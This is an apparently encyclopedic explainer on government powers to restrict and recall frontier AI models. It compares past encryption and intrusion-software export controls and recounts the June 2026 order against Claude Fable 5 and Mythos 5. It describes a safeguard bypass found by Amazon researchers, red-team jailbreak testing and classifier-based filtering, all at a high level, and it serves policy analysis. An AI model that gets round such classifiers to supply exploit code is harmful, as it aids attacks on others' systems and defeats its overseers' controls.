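# Expert advocacy on government restrictions on the release and recall of advanced AI models

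## What governments can do to an AI model, and how experts take part

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. In 2026 governments began to delay, restrict and withdraw some of these models on security grounds, mainly because a model that can analyze software well can also find ways to break into it. Security experts and AI researchers have argued publicly for and against these steps. How much a government can achieve depends mainly on where the model runs.

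### Hosted models and downloadable models

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some companies keep this file on their own servers. Their customers use the model through an app, or send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), and receive only its answers. Other developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone with good enough hardware can download and run the model.

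*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to a free download of weights, data and code. Whether a company can take a model back depends on whether it offers the model through an API or as a download. A company that hosts its model can cut off one customer or all of them, and can push a repair to every user at once. It can do neither once it has published the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers and download sites can stop further downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on.

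Some writers think this makes governments sound more helpless than they are. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users would still need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and a US ban can reach all of those. This is right for casual users, but security agencies worry about motivated people who have already stored a copy. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from hosting platforms as a significant barrier to the first group but not to the second.

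Keeping weights private gives no permanent guarantee either, because someone may steal them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft, though they doubted that current security would stop the most sophisticated attackers.

### The range of government tools

A restriction is a government limit on who may use a model or when a company may release it. Withdrawal means stopping the further supply of a released model, and recall means ending the use of a model that people already have. For a hosted model, the two are nearly the same, because new and existing customers all lose access when the company stops serving it. For example, the June order, a US Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026, formally barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Hendrix (2026) reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its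 Fable and Mythos* that the company disabled both models for all customers in order to comply. A government can also order the withdrawal of an open-weight model, but a recall would require finding every copy.

The tools available to governments run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

- In voluntary testing, a company shows a model to government testers before release and the government has no power to block the launch, which is how Tech Times, in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), described President Trump's executive order of June 2026.
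- Reporting duties oblige a company to tell the state about dangerous incidents, as in the California law that the California Governor's Office (2025) announced, with civil penalties for companies that fail to comply.
- Under mandatory testing, independent testers examine the model whether the company likes it or not, a rule that California officials proposed in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).
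- Under licensing, a company needs a permit before it may supply the model to some or all users.
- With an emergency shutdown order, officials make a company switch a model off at once, and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers a bipartisan bill of July 2026 that would give this power to the US Department of Homeland Security.

Export control, the form of licensing that matters most here, requires a government licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign persons. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a deemed export, so the rules can apply to a company's own foreign engineers in California. The Biden administration wrote export controls for model weights, but Just Security notes that they covered only closed models. The Commerce Department began to rescind the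 rule on 13 May 2025 and told its officials not to enforce it, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

In practice the categories overlap. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) cited two unnamed people who said that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals. By October the administration had still not published a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described as licensing in all but name. A company that depends on official goodwill may well treat a request as an order, so the legal label is a weak guide to how much pressure the company is under.

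### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dual-use skills

Companies that host models protect them with layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, partly by attacking it and training it on the attacks that worked. They also filter what users type and what the model writes, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is a way to get the model to do what the safeguards should prevent.

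Jailbreaks are common. Bengio and colleagues mention one project in which members of the public contributed over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers repair the weaknesses they know about, but attackers find others. A jailbreak alone is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because practically every model can be jailbroken. It matters much more what the jailbreak unlocked, how reliably it works, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. An attacker may not need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because users can train away its refusals on their own machines, where the developer cannot see them.

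A technology is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and searching for software flaws is one of the clearest examples. A program's maintainer has to find the flaw, work out what an intruder could do with it, write a repair, and run a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. An attacker needs the first two steps and can also learn from the test, because it has to try to exploit the flaw to show that the repair works. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export rules, described the maintainer's work as "the find, fix, and test loop defenders run every day" in remarks quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. She called it the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security.

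Kapoor and colleagues observe that asking a model to look for vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse. The company that runs the filters therefore has to tell defenders from attackers when their requests may look identical, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also block some defenders.

Whether advanced AI models help attackers or defenders more is an open question. Attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must fix them all, but defenders have their own code and logs and can search first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. That figure does not measure how many were fixed before an attacker could use them.

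### Marginal risk

If attackers already have other tools, the danger that matters for a decision about one model is the danger this model adds. Kapoor and colleagues framed the idea for open-weight models under the name of marginal risk. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is available − expected harm if it is not

Every other tool and every defence stays in place on both sides of the subtraction. To estimate the difference, the paper sets out six questions:

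1. What exactly is the threat, who would carry it out, and with what resources?
2. How large is the risk already, given the tools that exist without the model?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that the model adds to the risk, beyond those tools and past those defences?
5. How easily could people defend against whatever it adds?
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

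The authors considered automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes, as well as free toolkits for testing break-ins. Defenders had layered protection and paid rewards to people who reported flaws. The authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find such flaws, and they judged the marginal risk low. When they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. They reached this conclusion even though the 25 authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models.

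They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six questions and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They added that this made those studies insufficient as evidence of added risk, but not wrong.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and has held up poorly. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues cited reports from AI developers that attackers, some of them linked to states, were using their models. The jump in discovered flaws also casts clear doubt on the second assumption. The six questions are still good, but officials in 2026 have to answer them again for each model.

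Conclusions about marginal risk also depend heavily on the baseline. An official who compares a new model with ordinary web search and a researcher who compares it with a rival model already on sale can draw opposite conclusions from the same test without either being mistaken. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the baseline is always the most recent rival, small increases in risk add up. If each new model raises the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the risk grows by about 63 percent after ten releases, even though no single release looks alarming. Marginal risk is also only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, or deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

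### How experts take part

An open letter is the quickest and most visible way for experts to take part. Within days of the June order, security practitioners wrote the June letter asking the government to lift it. A letter shows that many qualified people hold a view, but it seldom has room for the evidence behind it.

Technical review is more detailed and involves fewer people. Moussouris examined the research on getting around Fable 5's safeguards and published her assessment. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, gave her the research. Her assessment may still be right, but there is reason to look for a second reviewer who did not get the research from the company.

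Governments also appoint advisers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California set up a group of academics when he vetoed a prominent AI bill, CalMatters reports, and in September 2026 he ordered a new round of expert advice. Advisers work closer to the decision than people who sign letters, but the politician picks them and decides what to ask them.

When an agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may send written comments, and in ordinary US rulemaking the agency must respond to the significant ones. This process is slow but leaves a thorough written record. It isn't available when the government issues a directive without publishing a draft first. An advantage of testimony before legislators is that opponents can ask questions, although the committee chooses the witnesses.

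Many experts work for the AI companies or under contract to them. They include red teams, who attack a product to find its weaknesses before others do. Their findings can lead to a restriction as well as prevent one. Reports from Amazon and another researcher reportedly helped prompt the June order. California's 2025 law also protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the California Governor's Office.

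Some experts take part through several of these routes. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study co-wrote the marginal risk paper, served as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* and advised California on its November 2026 plan. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, the paper's first two authors, belonged to that report's writing group. This overlap is not improper, but it means that agreement between two expert documents may provide less independent confirmation than it seems to.

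### Telling influence from coincidence

A government may restrict an AI model and then change course some weeks after experts object in a letter. The letter may have caused the change, but the timing alone does not show that it did. This problem arises in every case of this kind.

Political scientists faced the same problem when studying environmental treaty talks. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that a campaign group has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes what negotiators do. According to a course summary at MIT OpenCourseWare, they recommend two methods. Process tracing means assembling evidence for each step that links the group's action to the outcome. Counterfactual analysis means considering what would have happened if the group had stayed silent.

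The text that officials adopt is probably the best evidence that experts influenced AI policy. If an unusual definition or exemption appears first in an expert's submission and then in the final rule, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials citing an expert's argument is weaker evidence, because they also cite experts to justify decisions they made for other reasons. An internal memo written before the decision is stronger evidence than a press release issued after it. Timing is mostly useful for ruling out influence, since a letter cannot have caused a decision that officials had already made, but a decision made after a letter may have had many other causes.

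Fable 5 returned about two weeks after the June letter, which may mean the signatories succeeded, but the outcome of the June order has another obvious explanation. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic had in the meantime hardened the model's security and added classifiers (filtering programs) to block attempts to get around its safeguards. The government may have acted because it listened to the experts, because it got the repair it wanted, or both.

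The influence of advisory groups is also hard to show. Newsom's order of September 2026 asked experts to consider a shutoff mechanism and independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Two months later the state published a plan that included emergency shutdown powers and independent testing. The plan closely matched the experts' advice, but the governor had already put both ideas in his request. Showing that the advisers had influence would require finding something they added or persuaded the state not to do.

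## Encryption and hacking tools: how security experts changed earlier export rules

People who oppose restrictions on AI models often cite two older disputes over export controls, one about strong encryption in the 1990s and the other about hacking tools after 2013. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris used both to argue against the treatment of Fable 5. Both disputes ended with looser rules. Official documents from both show fairly well what the experts achieved, though their influence is much easier to show for hacking tools than for encryption.

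### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The simplest attack on most ciphers is to try every key, and each extra bit of key length doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until the end of 1996 the US government licensed exports of encryption as munitions. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) then moved all but military cryptography to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out Commerce's terms the same day. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, although mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be exempted after a single review. Until the end of 1998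 companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to help build and sell "recoverable" encryption, which let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. The department checked every six months whether they were keeping this promise.

President Clinton ruled out in advance, by decree, the argument that exports added little risk because foreigners could get the same products elsewhere. He determined that exports might do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that neither the public nor the courts could examine the relevant facts without exposing secrets.

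Cryptographers objected on technical grounds. In January 1996 seven specialists, including the public-key pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, recommended keys of at least 75 bits, or 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. The Business Software Alliance, an industry lobby, had supported their meeting. A larger group argued in 1997 that recoverable encryption would be costly, and less secure because it gave attackers a new way to get at the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made it hard to defend 56-bit keys as adequate by building a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

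Other opponents went to court. The 1996 rule controlled source code on a disk but not the same code in print. Officials said they were regulating what software does on a computer, regardless of any ideas it might also express. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student, argued that source code is speech and that the government could not require him to get a licence to publish it. A federal judge agreed in 1996, as did two of three appeal judges in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the rules changed before it could rule again. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls. People sometimes overstate what these cases established,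 including those who now apply the argument to model weights.

The White House announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to foreign customers other than governments, usually after a technical review. They could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review, which removed much of the deemed export problem. Exports of non-retail products to foreign governments still generally needed a licence, and the embargo on seven countries stayed in place.

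The best evidence that experts influenced the change is the treatment of source code. Anyone could now put freely licensed encryption code on the internet without review, as long as they emailed the department a copy or the web address. This is close to what Bernstein had sued for, and it came eight months after the ruling in his favour. However, the department explained the change partly by the rise of open-source development and did not mention the case. Commercial interests explain the longer keys equally well. Software companies wanted the foreign sales, and the rule includes a promise to protect US exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members. The cryptographers were right about key lengths, but a large industry wanted the same change, so their influence is hard to separate from the industry's.

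### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

Products shaped by the export controls remained in use after the controls ended. The protocol that secures web traffic, called SSL and later TLS, offers several encryption methods, and a browser and a server agree on one at the start of each connection. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, explain that TLS 1.0 included deliberately weakened "export-grade" methods to comply with the US rules. The next version of the standard dropped these methods, but widely used software kept supporting them so that old products could still connect.

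Few people worried about this. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), specialists wrongly believed that hardly any servers still offered the weak methods and that breaking a separate key for every connection was too much trouble.

Beurdouche and colleagues described FREAK, an attack in which someone positioned between a browser and a server changes the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys are much longer than those of ordinary ciphers because attackers can break them by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key. Browsers should reject the server's reply, but several accepted it because of a bug. The attacker factors the key in a few hours and can then use the result to read or change traffic until the server generates a new key, which typically happens when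 it restarts.

A related attack, Logjam, targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange and needed no bug in the browser. In this exchange, the two sides agree on a large prime p and a base g, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends gᵃ mod p, the other sends gᵇ mod p, and both compute the shared secret gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper has to work out a or b. Most of that work depends only on the prime, so someone who does it once can reuse it against every server with the same prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week on the calculation for a 512-bit prime and could then break each connection in about a minute. A flaw in TLS let them pass off the weak 512-bit exchange as a normal one, because the server's signature did not cover which method it had chosen.

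"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" (2015) found that 8.4 percent of secure domains among the million most popular sites still supported the export-grade key exchange. Of these domains, 92 percent used one of two primes. The more common prime was added to the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the United States relaxed its rules, so programmers were still adding export-grade settings to new software when no law required them.

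Adrian concluded in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the regulations ended up harming even people who used modern cryptography. That conclusion is fair, but the regulations were only part of the cause. Programmers could have removed the weak methods at any time after 2000, and both attacks also depended on separate mistakes in the protocol or the software. The figures measure how many connections an attacker could have broken, and nobody knows how many were broken.

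### The control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of states, 41 in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member then controls exports of the listed items through its own laws. In December 2013, the group added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, the target was spyware that companies sold to governments.

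To meet the definition, intrusion software had to be designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) summarizes it. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled products made to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" required to develop it, which includes technical know-how. They did not control intrusion software itself.

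That last item caused most of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short exploit that gets past the program's protections and runs her own code. The exploit fits the definition of intrusion software, so an explanation of how to build it may be controlled technology, and emailing that explanation to Germany is an export. People responding to an attack face the same problem when they send the attackers' control software, along with their own analysis of it, to colleagues abroad. Just Security pointed out at the time that the new language did not clearly distinguish spyware from vulnerability information or automatic updaters.

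Others read the text more narrowly. Slides about the Wassenaar Arrangement on a Singapore government site list malware samples, bug bounty reports (flaws reported for a reward) and open-source testing tools as outside the control. The control also seems to have affected some of its intended targets. According to Just Security, the French firm VUPEN, which sold exploits for previously unknown flaws, responded by limiting sales to approved agencies in approved countries.

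There is less evidence that the controls harmed defenders than the later argument might suggest. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork could have delayed the response to the 2017 WannaCry worm by days or weeks. She also wrote that every member except the United States had adopted the controls by then, but she gave no case of such a delay. In one case of real harm, Hewlett-Packard withdrew as a sponsor of a 2015 hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to get licences in time.

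### From the 2015 draft to the 2017 exemptions

The American draft was stricter than the text it was meant to implement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published on 20 May, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It expressly covered commercial penetration testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by breaking into them, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would have refused licences by default for anything that had or supported zero-day capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. EFF noted that Britain's version did not restrict vulnerability reporting.

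US law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual requirement to consult, but the department asked for comments anyway. It admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked specifically whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that the controls would obstruct research. They also objected that the definition covered ordinary protective software, which often works by modifying other programs. These companies had products to sell abroad, so their objections were partly commercial. Privacy International had no commercial interest and wanted to limit spyware exports, but it also found that the draft lacked clear protection for researchers.

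The department first tried to explain the rule by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions. That prompted more objections, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). In early 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls as they stood and would try to get the international text changed. She attributed the decision to feedback from industry and input from Congress, academia and civil society.

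All the other members had to agree to any change in the text. From June 2016, Moussouris and Iain Mulholland took part in the working group meetings as technical experts and helped clarify the wording. The members' plenary in December 2016 did not agree to the main changes, and Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for them, urged the incoming Trump administration to keep trying. The administration did, with public support from industry groups including BSA (2017), the software lobby that had supported the cryptographers' meeting in the 1990s.

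In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the relevant technology controls. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records the new notes and defines both terms. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) quotes the wording that the controls "do not apply" to either activity. Another note exempted certain software updates. The rest of the control on intrusion tools remained, and the United States did not issue its own version, based on the revised text, until 2021.

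Evidence of expert influence is rarely stronger than this. The experts named two activities that the 2013 text had covered by accident, and the 2017 text exempted both by name. Pritzker, a cabinet secretary, had explained in a letter why she changed course, and Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that industry and the research community had helped to clarify the controls. Any one person's contribution is harder to judge. Moussouris joined the talks after Pritzker's letter, so her work there cannot explain the US reversal, though it may well have shaped the exemptions. Her own account is the main source on what happened in those meetings.

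### How well the comparison with AI models works

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. When a foreign bank got stronger encryption in 2000, spies and police found its messages harder to read, but nobody's computers became easier to break into. A model that is good at finding software flaws, however, can help its user attack someone else. The history of encryption is therefore a poor guide to how much harm such a model might do, even if it is useful for understanding how controls can go wrong.

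Intrusion software is a closer match to AI models, because the same exploit can help someone fix a system or break into it. But the members' 2017 solution, which exempted certain activities, would be hard to apply to AI. A researcher who discloses a flaw usually has evidence of doing so, such as a report addressed to the software's maker. The company that hosts a model can usually see only the request, so an exemption for defensive use of AI would probably need some other test, such as checks on who the customers are.

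The comparison also depends on where the model runs. Encryption code spread as copies, as open-weight models do, so export controls could do little about code already abroad. A company can switch off a hosted model, but attackers can then move to a foreign one of similar ability. Officials therefore need to consider whether substitutes are available, which Clinton refused to do for encryption in 1996. Hosting also makes mistakes easier to undo. A company can loosen an excessive filter for all its users in one update, whereas export-grade encryption was spread across many servers. Adrian and colleagues found a single export-grade prime on about 564,000 of them.

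One problem with the encryption rules does carry over to hosted models. Rules aimed at foreigners are hard to confine to foreigners when everyone uses the same system. The encryption rules restricted only exports, but American websites ended up supporting weak ciphers as well. The June order likewise named only foreign nationals, and Americans lost access too.

Correcting the Wassenaar text took four years, but a frontier model can be out of date within months. Experts who object to a restriction on a particular model need an answer in days or weeks, which leaves little time for the patient drafting that worked in 2017.

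### The dispute over AI cryptography research in December 2026

In December 2026 cryptography was in dispute again, this time over research rather than the release of a model. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Other reports attributed the request to the National Security Agency (NSA), which disputed them, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and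 Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supported careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies. She opposed slowing the research itself, arguing that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The two companies cited her the next day in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They announced no pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The companies have an obvious interest in continuing the work, and there is no public evidence that her article changed the government's position.

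## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two specific AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the action as the first known case of its kind. Older export controls on encryption and hacking tools covered whole classes of product. Anthropic released both models on 9 June and switched them off on 12 June, a few hours after the order arrived. The department cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

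### Project Glasswing and the release of 9 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and software maintainers so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

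In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic attributed this to several months of work, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards and different users. Fable 5 uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 has the hacking safeguards removed, and at launch only Glasswing partners could use it. The classifiers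 were therefore the main safeguard against public use of the model's hacking skills, which Anthropic called the strongest of any model in the world.

Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack those filters. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and wrote that probably nobody could rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch the people using them, and for this purpose it began keeping all customer traffic on these models for 30 days.

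### From Amazon's report to the order

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to two people familiar with Amazon, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models.

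At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name them. Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, and Jassy may not have expected one. Amazon says it does not disclose the details of such conversations with governments.

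Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. According to the White House, a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organisation, a global telecom firm, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report prompted a step that part of the government already wanted.

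The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

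### How a letter about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, normally writes rules that apply to every exporter, but with this kind of letter it can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published draft or public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

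Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers on which the letter rested. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

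The order covered far more than those countries. Lutnick required a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Under the deemed export rule, giving controlled technology to an Indian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to India. On Lutnick's reading, letting her use Fable 5 was such an export, whether she worked for Anthropic or for one of its customers.

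Anthropic decided that it could comply with the order only by disabling both models for everyone. In principle, it could have kept serving Americans and applied for licences to serve everyone else. But the order took effect immediately, Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even checking every account holder would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, many customers had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee could use Fable 5 through an internal tool without dealing with Anthropic.

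It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. Its argument holds only if the model is a controlled technology and using a hosted model counts as exporting that technology. Mayer Brown calls both claims novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

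Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best arguments for the government. One is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A programmer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export.

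Another argument is that a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a controlled item, such as certain attack software. Rozenshtein finds this arguable and thinks the order had a plausible legal framework. But in his letter, Lutnick named the models, not any kind of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items. The deemed export rule clearly covers only the few foreign employees at Anthropic who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein observes that they may include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

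Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court much less reason to rule on the order.

### The evidence on each side

The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly the White House official in charge of AI policy. He wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said officials then acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had patched it. Tom's Hardware's *US government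 warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes him as saying he believed this to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

People close to Anthropic deny that the company refused to fix anything. One told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic clearly told officials that the bypass was not serious, because it said so publicly that night. It had a repair ready by the end of June but could hardly have produced one in an afternoon. In practice, it had to decide on 12 June whether to withdraw the models, and it declined until the letter came.

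Anthropic has published more than the government on the technical question. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model Anthropic tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code, which the first statement had not mentioned.

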